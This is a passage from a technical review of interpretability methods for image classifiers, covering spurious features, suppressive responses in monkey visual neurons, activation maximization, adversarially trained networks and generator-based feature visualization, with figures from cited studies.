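To measure the problem in other classifiers, the group collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features, all showing the feature without the class object. They estimated how often a classifier gives a real test image of the class a higher probability for that class than it gives one of these photographs. A classifier unaffected by the spurious features would score close to 1. Their own robust network scored 0.630, a strong network trained only on ImageNet scored 0.882, and the best network pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet scored 0.921. The robust network's score is low partly because each photograph had to mislead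 at least two of four classifiers, and that network was one of the four. The other two networks were not, so their errors are better evidence that the training images cause the problem.

The group also removed the positive contribution of the spurious components from the logits. The robust network's score rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. Changing the components changed the network's behaviour, which supports the interpretation in a way that looking at images cannot. The count of 322 is incomplete, however, because it covers only ten components per class under strict criteria. An earlier search with looser criteria found 630 spurious features in 357 classes but missed the bird feeder.

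### The low tail in visual neurons

Researchers have studied the low end most thoroughly in the brain. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded from the visual areas V1 and V4 of macaques. They fitted networks to predict each neuron's response and kept the neurons whose responses were predicted well enough, 443 in V1 and 205 in V4. For each neuron, they gave 1.2 million photographs equal contrast within the part of the image that the neuron responds to, then used the networks to rank the photographs by predicted response.

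Some neurons are nearly silent until the right image appears. Others fire at a moderate rate even when the monkey looks at a grey screen, so their activity can fall as well as rise. The second kind often had both a feature that excited it and one that suppressed it, which Karantzas and colleagues call dual-feature selectivity. In V4, for example, one set of contours, colours or textures might excite a neuron while a quite different set suppressed it. The two features did not seem to be opposites in any consistent way, so one could not have predicted what suppressed a neuron from what excited it.

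The lowest-ranked photographs for these neurons also resembled one another. A model of human similarity judgments rated the ten lowest images as more alike than random images for all 168 such neurons in V4 and for 281 of 315 in V1. The figures for the ten highest images were about the same. This resemblance does not arise automatically, because the lowest images had nothing in common in a simulation of a standard "complex cell", which responds to an edge wherever it falls within a small area.

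Karantzas and colleagues tested whether the low end helps to explain responses to ordinary images. They tried to predict V4 responses from two numbers, an image's similarity to the neuron's most and least exciting photographs. For neurons that can be suppressed, the two similarities explained 23% of the variance on average, and replacing either photograph with a random one made the predictions worse. For the nearly silent neurons, they explained 13%, and the least exciting photograph contributed almost nothing. These figures are modest, and the responses were themselves predictions by the fitted networks.

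Real recordings supported the distinction, though with far fewer images. For each neuron, the group took the test image with the lowest predicted response and checked the recorded response. In neurons that can be suppressed, the recorded response was below the rate for a grey screen. In nearly silent neurons, it could be almost anywhere in the neuron's range, because most images evoke about the same weak response and their order is mostly noise.

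Lad and colleagues also used networks of this kind, and their descriptions of the low end worked much better in V4 than in V1. To test how much of their success came from shifting, rotating and resizing each new picture to fit the neuron, they made the same adjustments to random photographs. The adjusted photographs drew responses below the 5th percentile for only 13.3% of V4 neurons and 23.5% of V1 neurons, far fewer than pictures made from the descriptions. With a stricter threshold, the 1st percentile, pictures made from the descriptions succeeded for 78.9% of neurons in V4 and 47.8% in V1, compared with 0% and 4.0% for the random photographs. The descriptions therefore capture something real about the low end in both areas. But the same networks chose the original photographs and judged the new pictures, so an error in a network could affect both steps. Karantzas and colleagues reduced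 this risk by checking their own extreme images with separately trained networks.

### What carries over to a logit

A histogram of a classifier's scores would show whether the lowest ones differ enough for their order to mean much. A logit has no lower bound, but its values may still bunch together at the bottom. The lion logit, for example, might be high for a few hundred lions and nearly constant for everything else, like the activation of a nearly silent neuron. The features of sparse autoencoders are an extreme case. According to Paulo and colleagues, fewer than one text in ten thousand activates a given feature, so almost the whole dataset shares the lowest score, zero.

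The other checks also apply to real images. One can test whether the lowest-ranked images are more alike than randomly chosen ones, and whether a second classifier, trained separately on the same data, also ranks them low. It also helps to compare images at equal contrast, because the overall level of the logits can vary with contrast and brightness.

Suppression below a baseline is harder to define for a logit than for a neuron. A neuron's baseline is its firing rate for a grey screen, and any lower rate counts as suppression. A logit has no such baseline, because training does not fix the average level of the logits. If each image's average logit is subtracted before ranking, a negative score means that the "lion" logit is below the average across classes for that image.

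In a classifier with a thousand classes, the images that score lowest for one class may also have many themes. Training lowers the lion logit on images of every other class, most strongly where the classifier gives "lion" too much probability, which happens mainly with lookalikes. This may be why Hesse and colleagues sometimes found a closely related class at the low end of a channel. But unrelated images could also score lowest, so it seems sensible to sort the lowest images into groups before describing them. A two-class classifier with a single score, where one class is at each end, is the closest match to a neuron with two features.

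### When the top of the dataset is not the top of the range

A ranking can only include examples from the dataset. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text through a language model with a sparse autoencoder of 131,000 features. On average, 15% of the features in a layer were never active, so the text contained no top examples for them. With a text collection closer to the autoencoder's training data, the share fell to 1%. In other cases, a dataset has top examples but an input outside it scores much higher, which can't be seen from the ranking.

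In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) studied face neurons, which are neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that respond much more to faces than to other objects. They included neurons whose average response to faces was more than three times that to other objects. They then evolved images for each neuron while recording from it. They started with noise, kept the images that drove the neuron best, and varied them using an image generator that can approximate objects but isn't limited to realistic ones.

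One neuron fired 26 spikes per second above its background rate for human faces, 18 above for monkey faces and 4 below for other objects. It fired 64 above background for the final evolved images, about two and a half times its response to human faces. The photographs alone would make "face neuron" seem the obvious description. This neuron's preference for evolved images was stronger than average. Across all the face neurons, evolved images produced about as strong a response as photographs of faces.

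People mostly did not see faces in the evolved images. Participants rated how face-like each image was from 1 to 5, and in a separate test said whether it contained a face. To account for the generator's unrealistic style, the comparison included face photographs redrawn with the same generator.

| Images | Average rating | "Yes, a face" |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 4.9 | 94% |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 3.1 | 84% |
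| Evolved for face neurons | 1.6 | 19% |
| Evolved for other neurons | 1.4 | 11% |
| Photographs of other objects | 1.2 | 5% |

So the generator's style explains only part of the low ratings. The small difference between the two kinds of evolved image suggests that the images evolved for face neurons do contain something face-like. When participants described these images in one word, the most common answer was "monkey" (14%), and 4% wrote "face".

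Among ordinary photographs, face neurons fired more for those that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. This held to some extent even among photographs without faces. The hypothesis that these neurons respond to how face-like an image is would therefore have passed a test on new photographs. It failed only on the evolved images, which caused much more firing than their ratings predicted.

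Two things limit the conclusion. The neurons were from monkeys and the raters were human, so the images may look more like faces to a monkey. Also, the comparison for the neuron above used only 30 faces and 22 other objects. A search through a million photographs might have found one that excited it just as much, perhaps even one without a face.

If the 50 highest-scoring photographs for "lion" all show lions, and the pattern holds in a second collection, that is good evidence about how the classifier scores photographs. It does not show that only lions score this high, or that no other kind of input scores higher.

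## Optimizing an image directly, with ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers

Ranking existing images by score can only find the highest-scoring one in the collection. Activation maximization instead changes an image until its score stops rising. With an ordinary classifier, the result usually looks like static, because an input only has to differ from the other classes to score high. Some researchers have therefore restricted the search until it returns recognizable images, while others have kept the search and trained the classifier differently.

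### The algorithm

Training adjusts a network's weights while the images stay fixed. Activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image:

1. Choose a starting image $x$, such as random noise, plain grey or the average training image.
2. Compute the objective, for example the logit of class $c$ minus a penalty on large pixel values, $z_c(x)-\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$.
3. Use backpropagation to find how the objective changes with each pixel value, and add a small multiple of this gradient to the image.
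4. Bring the image back within its limits, either by cutting off values beyond black and white or by rescaling the whole image to a fixed norm.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the objective barely rises, or for a fixed number of steps.

For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and no other constraints on the image, the search ends at $x=w/(2\lambda)$, which is a scaled copy of the weights. Halving $\lambda$ doubles the image's contrast and changes nothing else. With a deep network, there can be many local maxima, so the result also depends on the starting image and the number of steps.

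To find the low end, one maximizes $-z_c(x)-\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$, where the penalty keeps its sign because pixel values should stay moderate here too. For the linear classifier, the result is $-w/(2\lambda)$, the photographic negative of the high end, so it adds no information. In a deep network, the two ends need not be negatives of each other. The starting image probably matters more at the low end. A grey image contains no lion, so it is hard to say what lowering its lion logit means. Starting from a photograph of a lion at least shows which changes lower the score fastest.

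### Logit or probability

Suppose a classifier gives a grey image the same logit for all thousand classes, so that "lion" has a probability of 0.1%. A search can bring this to 99% by raising the lion logit by 11.5. It can also leave the lion logit alone and lower the other 999 by 11.5 each, which doesn't require anything lion-like in the image. The gradient of the log-probability contains both options:

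$$\nabla\log p_c=\nabla z_c-\sum_k p_k\nabla z_k$$

The first term raises the logit of the chosen class, and the second lowers each logit in proportion to its class's current probability. As $p_c$ approaches 1, the two terms cancel and the search stalls. A search on the logit alone doesn't stall this way because it has no second term.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose the logit for this reason, and got less clear images when they tried the probability. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better-looking images from logits but were less sure why. Optimizing through the softmax may just be harder. However, they also tried an equivalent form of the probability objective that is usually easier to optimize, and it seemed no better, which is weak evidence against that explanation.

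Some measurements fit the first explanation. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, compared the highest logit for correctly classified handwritten digits with the highest logit for digits altered to cause an error. The highest logit averaged 16.5 for the ordinary digits, and 10.8, 8.8 and 3.4 for three methods of alteration. They suggest that lowering the competing logits is easier than raising the target logit. The 3.4 is weak support because it comes from DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the answer and does not optimize for high confidence. All three methods also make only small changes to an existing image, whereas activation maximization can change it completely.

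The logit also has a weakness, because it rises when all the logits rise together, and their common level can depend on contrast and brightness. No score avoids both problems, because if adding a constant to every logit leaves a score unchanged, as with the margin and the probability, then lowering all the other logits by 1 has the same effect on that score as raising the lion logit by 1.

The choice between logit and log-probability matters more when minimizing the score. Suppose the lion probability is already close to zero and "container ship" has nearly all the rest. Lowering the log-probability of "lion" then means following $\nabla z_{\text{ship}}-\nabla z_{\text{lion}}$, which gives raising the ship logit the same weight as lowering the lion logit. The search tends to end at an input that scores high for whichever class was already ahead. Minimizing the logit doesn't favour any particular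 other class in this way.

### From digits to fooling images

Activation maximization looked promising at first. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) to study the internal units of small networks trained without labels on handwritten digits or 12-pixel-wide patches of photographs. They started from random pixels and rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the training images. They tried nine random starts for each unit, and most led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because a unit's activation is a complicated function of the image. Some patterns looked like incomplete digits, and others like corners.

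With patches 20 pixels wide, different starting points no longer led to the same result, and Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked on smaller images because they were so simple. Keeping the pixel values within the valid range also made the digit patterns worse, so the readable results were not strictly valid images.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to class scores, using a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in a thousand classes. They started from the average training image and maximized the class logit with the penalty given above. The resulting images contained recognizable parts, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often repeated across the frame. A single image could show several aspects of a class.

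In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tested how confident a classifier could be about images that people cannot recognize. They used AlexNet, which was close to the state of the art in 2012, and repeated the search of Simonyan and colleagues, but maximized the class probability. They started from the average image plus faint noise and stopped when the probability reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognizable.

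They also tried an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. It keeps the best image so far for each class, makes random changes, and replaces an image whenever a changed version scores higher. When it altered pixels individually, AlexNet's median confidence was only 21.6% after 20,000 rounds, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. They then had it evolve small formulas that compute a colour from a pixel's position, which favours symmetry and repetition. The median rose to 88.1% after only 5,000 rounds. AlexNet's median confidence on real test photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it classified correctly.

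Someone who knows the intended class of one of these fooling images can often see why it scores well. The image for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated an element, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence slightly. The network seemed to add up local evidence regardless of whether the whole arrangement made sense.

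A second copy of AlexNet, trained from different random weights, gave 64% of the images the same top label as the first, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand classes. But both copies were more than 99% confident in the same label for only 6% of the images. When the two networks had different architectures, 17% to 21% of the images got the same label from both. So the images contain patterns that different networks learn from the same photographs, but the extreme confidence depends mostly on the particular network.

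Evolutionary search worked less well on dog and cat breeds, which make up a large share of the thousand classes. One explanation from Nguyen and colleagues is that a high probability for "Japanese spaniel" requires a low score for "Blenheim spaniel", and few patterns raise one breed's score without raising the other's. Maximizing the logit would avoid this obstacle. The probability may therefore be the better objective for learning what separates two similar classes, although it produces less attractive pictures.

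Training on the fooling images helped only in part. Adding 9,000 of them to AlexNet's training set as a class of their own lowered the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network had mainly learned to recognize the style of the formulas. It also assigned the fooling class to 45 of 70 recognizable pictures that people had bred on a website with the same kind of formula. Retraining did not help a network trained on handwritten digits, where the median confidence was still 99.15% after 15 rounds.

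### What blur, jitter and frequency limits remove

A regularizer is anything added to the search to keep the image reasonable. The penalty on large pixel values is one, but it does little against static, because faint static adds little to the penalty. Olah and colleagues trace some of the static to the network's design. Many layers skip positions or keep only the largest value in a small area, which puts a checkerboard pattern into the gradient, and the search copies that pattern into the image.

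Blurring the image after each step removes fine detail of every kind, including the detail in edges, fur and lettering. A blur with a standard deviation of one pixel reduces stripes one pixel wide to about 1% of their contrast, but leaves stripes eight pixels wide at about 93%. A heavily blurred search therefore cannot show that a classifier relies on fur, even if it does. Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels has much the same effect.

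Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, so the search has to raise the average score over many positions. This removes patterns that work only when they line up exactly with the network's internal grid. For a linear classifier, jitter amounts to averaging the weights over all the shifts, which blurs them. A deep network can recognize fur wherever it is, so fur survives jitter, though it wouldn't survive blurring. Small random rotations and changes of size also remove patterns that depend on an exact angle or scale.

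A frequency limit can also apply to the optimization steps instead of the image. The image is written as a sum of waves, which are stripes of different widths and directions, scaled so that the same step changes broad stripes more than narrow ones. The objective stays the same, and narrow stripes can still build up if the gradient keeps increasing them. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the scaling only speeds up the search or also leads it to a different maximum. Since every search stops after a limited number of steps, the scaling limits fine detail in practice.

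Their full recipe runs for 2,560 steps. Each step shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. The results are far clearer than static, but much of the clarity may come from the recipe, which would produce smooth colours, clean outlines and a lack of static with almost any classifier. The regularizers can also lower the score. When Nguyen and colleagues added stronger blurring, some pictures became clearer, but many classes never reached 99% confidence.

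A regularized picture can still reflect the score that produced it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) used the 2017 recipe on the network ResNet50. Their score measured how well an image's internal activity matched a "car" direction, found by training a linear classifier on 50 images with cars and 50 without. The resulting picture showed road and vegetation as well as car parts. They then trained a second classifier without any cars, using images that the first had wrongly labelled as cars. When they removed the part of the first direction that it shared with the second, the road and vegetation became much fainter. The recipe was the same, so this change must have come from the score. Directions for boats and horses gave pictures with water and grass.

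Comparing different networks using the same search method is less conclusive. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran 1,000 steps of a similar search on the logits of four networks. For "ladybug", all four produced red and black spots. MobileNet, the smallest, tended to repeat whole insects, while a vision transformer produced a more diffuse image. They attribute this diffuseness to the way transformers combine information from the entire image. The search method may be partly responsible, because such searches leave more static in images made with vision transformers than in those made with the older networks for which Olah and colleagues developed them.

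### Fixing the spectrum

Fel, Boissin and colleagues measured that static in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). They used the 2017 method to make pictures for all thousand logits of a vision transformer, and the pictures had much more energy in fine detail than photographs do. The researchers had not seen this in older networks such as VGG.

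Their own method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude, which is its contrast, and a phase, which determines where its stripes lie. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet and searches only over the phases. People recognize objects mainly from phase, so the search can still change what matters most to a viewer. Erhan and colleagues had fixed the norm of the image, which limits its total energy, but MACO fixes the energy of each wave, so the search can't move energy from broad shapes into static.

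Fel and colleagues made 500 pictures for each of three networks and tested whether six other classifiers assigned them to the intended class. For the ResNet, the classifiers did so for an average of 91% of the pictures made with MACO and 38% of those made with the 2017 method. For the two vision transformers, the averages were 81% and 64% with MACO, and 40% for both with the 2017 method. The MACO pictures were also closer than the 2017 method's to real photographs of the class in the networks' internal features.

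An ablation on one of the transformers shows where the gain comes from. The distance in the table below is from each picture to real images of its class. The FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the whole set of pictures with a set of photographs, and two large sets of real photographs would score close to zero. MACO's random changes are added noise and crops that keep about a quarter of the image.

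| Method | Distance | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method without random changes | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |
| 2017 method with random changes | 673 | 259 | 3.2 |
| MACO without crops or noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| MACO with noise only | 680 | 299 | 8.2 |
| MACO with crops and noise | 618 | 208 | 5.1 |

Within each method, the pictures become more realistic as the logit falls. The random changes reduce the logit by about three quarters for the 2017 method and by more than half for MACO. The clear pictures therefore have logits well below the highest that the same search can reach, so it is wrong to call one "the input that maximizes the logit".

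Fixing the magnitudes alone also helps little. Without random changes, MACO is slightly better than the 2017 method on distance and slightly worse on FID. Its advantage appears only when crops and noise are added. These differ from the random changes in the 2017 method, so they may account for part of the gain.

A linear classifier helps to explain why the magnitudes alone are not enough. Take a grey-scale image of 224 by 224 pixels and a classifier whose weights are equally strong at every frequency. If the image has equal energy at every frequency and random phases, lining up all the phases with the weights raises the logit to about 220 standard deviations above the mean. If the magnitudes instead fall off as they do in photographs, the figure is still about 140. The image then has a natural spectrum but a very unnatural arrangement of phases. (Real photographs do not have random phases,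 so this is only a rough guide.)

Fel and colleagues also asked 174 people to judge which of two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, would get the higher score for a class. People who had seen MACO pictures of the class did better than those who had seen pictures from the 2017 method. Those who had seen the 2017 pictures did not do significantly better than people who had seen none. So MACO's pictures convey something about the networks. But Fel and colleagues warn that a faithful picture may sometimes need an unnatural spectrum, for instance to show a spurious feature, and MACO rules out such spectra.

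*VITAL* (2025) uses more information from real images. It matches whole distributions of values, because matching only their averages and variances would oversimplify them. To do this, it sorts the values from the synthetic image and from real ones, then adjusts the synthetic image to bring the two sorted lists closer. The network under study classified the resulting images correctly more often than it did MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that links images with text, recognized them much better than those from any competing method. People in two user studies also found them easier to interpret, although some of the images looked like paintings. Taking more information from real images makes it harder to tell which parts of the picture come from the classifier.

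### Adversarially trained classifiers

Changing the classifier makes it possible to drop most of the regularizers. Adversarial training exposes a classifier to the worst small alteration of each training image:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(y,f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximization searches within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the image $x$ for the version $x'$ on which the classifier $f$ has the highest loss $L$ for the correct label $y$. This is activation maximization, except that it changes the image to increase this loss and moves it back whenever a step takes it farther than $\varepsilon$ from $x$. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on $x'$.

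A small example shows how this affects the gradient. Suppose two independent features separate two classes. A visible feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint feature averages +0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The faint feature is more reliable, with 97.7% accuracy alone, compared with 84.1% for the visible one. The best ordinary linear classifier uses both, reaches 98.7% accuracy, and gives the faint feature 200 times as much weight as the visible one. Activation maximization on this classifier therefore changes the faint feature and hardly changes the visible one.

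If an adversary can move every input by a distance of 0.1, five times the average size of the faint feature, the ordinary classifier is wrong almost every time. The best linear classifier against this adversary gives the faint feature about a fifth as much weight as the visible one. It is right 82% of the time under attack and 84% otherwise. Robustness lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs here because the faint feature is informative. The robust classifier's gradient points mainly along the visible feature, so activation maximization now produces a change that a person could see.

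Even with a robust classifier, the highest-scoring input can be far from the data, because the logit keeps rising as the visible feature grows. Adversarial training changes the direction in which the search leaves the data. The search will probably produce exaggerated versions of recognizable features, which may be meaningful to a person and still out-of-distribution.

In 2019 Santurkar, Engstrom and colleagues used a single robust classifier to generate images. They sampled a blurry starting image from a simple statistical model of the class's photographs, then took gradient steps to raise the class probability while staying within a set distance of that image. This produced recognizable objects without a separately trained generator, although some of the colour and layout came from the starting image rather than the classifier.

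Augustin and colleagues compared ordinary and robust classifiers on CIFAR-10. They started from a real image and searched within a given distance of it for the version with the highest probability for a chosen class. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.5 typically changes each value by about two of the 256 levels in an 8-bit image, which is hard to see.

An ordinary network gave one photograph a 63% probability of "car" and 36% of "ship". At a distance of 0.5, the search could bring either class to 100% by adding what looked like meaningless fine noise. An adversarially trained network gave a photograph of a dog a 5% probability of "dog". The search raised this to 46% at a distance of 0.5, 89% at 1.0 and 99% at 1.5, and features of a dog appeared in the image. In other images, the search added pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer.

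RATIO, the combined training method that Augustin and colleagues proposed, runs a similar search around images unrelated to the classes and trains the classifier to assign low confidence to every class on the images it finds. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to a distance of 0.5.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average confidence on unrelated images |
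|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% |
| RATIO, ε = 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% |

Adversarial training with ε = 0.5 even raised the average confidence on unrelated photographs of house numbers from 61.5% to 67.1%, while RATIO with ε = 0.25 lowered it to 11.1%. The two kinds of robust classifier gave similar pictures when the search began from an ordinary CIFAR-10 image, but differed when it began from an unrelated one. In one example, the adversarially trained network was 84% confident in "truck" at a distance of 0.5, before strong features of a truck were visible. A RATIO network's confidence in "cat" rose from 13% to only 34% at a distance of 1.0, and reached 97% at 2.0.

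A high score from a RATIO network is therefore better evidence that an image contains something recognizable than that the image is realistic. On larger photographs, Augustin and colleagues could often tell that a picture was synthetic because its parts did not fit together.

These pictures also describe the robust classifier, which may not be the one somebody wants to understand. In the example with two features, the ordinary classifier depends mostly on the faint feature, which a picture made with the robust classifier would barely show. Neuhaus and colleagues dealt with this by using a robust network to find candidate features such as graffiti, then testing ordinary classifiers on real photographs.

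People respond to the same changes, even when the changes are small. In 2023 Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo slightly altered photographs of objects, using either ordinary or robust networks to choose the alterations, and asked people what they saw. Alterations from ordinary networks had almost no effect on the answers, but alterations of the same size from robust networks often changed the category people reported, and could push their answers towards a category chosen in advance. The changes that raise a robust network's score therefore overlap considerably with those that affect what people see, although robust classifiers and people still disagree about many images.

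## Searching for extremes among realistic images

A generative prior contains much more information about what photographs show than blur, jitter or a fixed spectrum. With such a prior, the search changes an image generator's input, or the steps by which the generator works, rather than changing pixels directly. The classifier then scores the generated image. The results can look like photographs even with an ordinary classifier. But, as Montavon and colleagues warned, a strong prior can produce a good-looking picture that hides the classifier's faults.

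### Changing the code behind an image

In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues trained a generator to rebuild photographs from codes. A code is a list of 4,096 numbers that AlexNet computes for a photograph. To make a picture of a class, they start with some code, draw the image, and let a classifier compute the log-probability of the class. Backpropagation through the classifier and then the generator shows how each number in the code affects this score. Each step changes the code $h$ as follows:

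$$h_{t+1}=h_t+\epsilon_1\big(R(h_t)-h_t\big)+\epsilon_2\nabla_h\log p(c\mid G(h_t))+\text{noise}$$

Here $G$ is the generator, and $R(h)$ is the code that AlexNet computes for the image $G(h)$. If $h$ is typical of real photographs, $R(h)$ should be almost the same as $h$, so the first term moves the search towards such codes. The second term raises the class probability, and the noise helps the search move between images. In the version that gave the best images, $\epsilon_2$ was 1 and $\epsilon_1$ only 0.00001. When $\epsilon_1$ was much larger, the search moved between generic images that no longer showed the target class.

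An earlier method from the same group lacked the first term. It tended to produce nearly the same picture from every starting point, and its pictures resembled the nine training photographs with the highest scores for the class. With the first term, the pictures looked more like a random selection from the class. Inception, a separate classifier, assigned 59.6% of them to the intended class, compared with 76.1% of real photographs. An earlier generator that covered all thousand classes made pictures half as wide, and Inception assigned 10.1% of those to the intended class. When the new pictures were shrunk to that width, the figure was 54.8%.

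The method can also show several things that excite one internal unit. The pictures for an AlexNet unit that earlier researchers had identified as a face detector included human faces, dog faces, masks, and houses whose windows looked like eye sockets. The houses suggest a mistake that the unit might make on real photographs, and someone looking only at a short list of top images could easily miss it.

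### Two versions of one photograph

In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) used Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text descriptions. It starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by an encoding of the text, until a picture remains. In the variant they chose, the same noise and encodings always produce the same picture, so the classifier's gradient can flow back through all 20 to 25 steps. The search adjusts the starting noise, the text encoding at each step, and an encoding of an empty text, which the model uses for contrast. The optimized encodings need not correspond to any words.

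The diffusion model only partly removes the problem of static. The gradient of an ordinary classifier on a picture of a bird was very noisy and did not concentrate on the bird. Augustin and colleagues therefore ran the classifier on 16 random crops of each picture, with some noise added, and averaged the results.

To explain a neuron, the method first found the noise and encodings that reproduce a real photograph. It then ran two searches from that point, one to raise the neuron's activation and one to lower it. A penalty discouraged changes to the main object but let the background vary. For a neuron that matters for the class "fiddler crab", the first search added sand around the crab and the second removed it. For a "prairie chicken" neuron, the searches likewise added and removed dry grass. In both cases the class probability changed greatly, although the animal hardly changed.

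Such a pair is easier to interpret than a row of top photographs, in which crabs, sand and sunlight all occur together. But the penalty partly determines the result, because a search that must leave the crab alone can only change the background. Augustin and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's activation came from outside the object in the optimized pictures. This share was 77% to 86% for four neurons that earlier researchers had labelled as responding to backgrounds, and 31% to 50% for four labelled as responding to objects. They note that the penalty inflates the range for the object neurons. The difference between the two groups is therefore better evidence than either range alone.

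They also tested some of the spurious features that Neuhaus and colleagues found by ranking photographs. Starting from pictures of a fireboat and an alligator, they increased the component of the "great white shark" logit that responds to water. The water's surface changed, and the classifier classified both images as "great white shark", even though the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark appeared.

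Another objective was the difference between two classifiers' probabilities for the same class. When the search raised the probability from a robust vision transformer relative to that from an ordinary one, objects kept their shapes but lost their texture and began to look like cartoons. In the opposite direction, the texture became richer and the shapes changed.

The most useful comparison was between a classifier trained on ImageNet and one based on CLIP, which picks the class whose name best matches the image. The search found waffles that CLIP labeled "waffle iron", a spoon on a wooden table that it labeled "wooden spoon", and stone bridges that it labeled "steel arch bridge". The group then searched a large collection of web images for similar photographs and found many for the spoon and the bridge. The result for waffles was less clear because some of them also misled the ImageNet classifier.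 The bridge error also occurs in ordinary test data, where CLIP labels 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts "steel arch bridge".

### Searching over words

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to actual words. BERT fills the blanks in a fixed sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence, and the classifier computes the class probability. The search adjusts only a short list of numbers placed in front of the sentence, which influence BERT's choice of words. It takes about ten minutes per class. The gradient reaching these numbers was very weak, so *DEXTER* adds a second objective that favours words that have worked well so far.

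They compared their prompts with three alternatives on 30 ImageNet classes, half chosen for their spurious features and half for their core features (those that belong to the class). They generated 100 images for each class and type of prompt. The table gives the average number of these images that activated the class. DiffExplainer is an earlier method that optimizes a text encoding without requiring it to match real words.

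| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

For the core classes, the class name alone did almost as well as the optimized prompt. The generator could already produce images of these classes from their names, and the classifier contributed almost nothing to the search, so a recognizable, high-scoring picture of such a class is weak evidence about the classifier. The optimized prompt gained 20 images over the class name in the spurious classes, where the features the classifier responds to differ more from the meaning of the name. This gain is uncertain because there were only 15 such classes and the standard deviations across them were above 30.

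A test on photographs of faces gives better evidence that the words reflect something real. The classifier had to recognize blond hair, and the dataset contained few blond men. Carnemolla and colleagues used the words that DEXTER found to pick out groups of photographs that the classifier might handle badly, then trained a new classifier to do well on the worst group. The new classifier was 91.3% accurate on that group, compared with 47.7% after ordinary training and 90.0% when training used the true groups.

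### The distribution closest to the data

These methods produce realistic pictures with high scores, but it is unclear how far each one departs from the data. DiG-IN's neuron pictures, for example, depend on the starting point, the step sizes and the number of steps, because nothing in the objective keeps the starting noise or the encodings typical. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) first defines a target distribution of images. Among all distributions $q$ with an average score of at least $m$, the target is the one closest to the data distribution $p$. Distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(q(x)/p(x))$ over images $x$ drawn from $q$.

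At the best $q$, moving a little probability from one image to another cannot bring any gain. This means that $\log(q(x)/p(x))-\beta s(x)$ must be the same for every image, where $s(x)$ is the score and $\beta$ is the exchange rate between score and distance. The solution is therefore

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

where $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With $\beta=0$, this is the data distribution. With $\beta=1$, an image that scores 5 points higher than another becomes $e^5$, or about 148, times as common relative to it as before. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is only 1.6. A larger $\beta$ gives a higher average score, so choosing $m$ amounts to choosing $\beta$. Reversing the sign of the score gives the low end.

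Adding the same constant to every image's score has no effect because the constant cancels in $Z(\beta)$, but an offset shared by all of an image's logits does not cancel if it differs between images. Multiplying all scores by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten, so the same $\beta$ can be mild for one classifier and extreme for another.

### Logit or class probability under a prior

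For the two bell curves from earlier, centred at −1 for class A and +1 for class B, the logit of B is $2x$, so with $\beta=1$ the formula multiplies each curve by $e^{2x}$. This shifts both curves two units to the right. The curve for A, now centred at 1, keeps its total weight, while the curve for B, now centred at 3, becomes $e^4$, or about 55, times as heavy. After normalization, 98% of the probability is in the curve for B and 2% in the curve for A.

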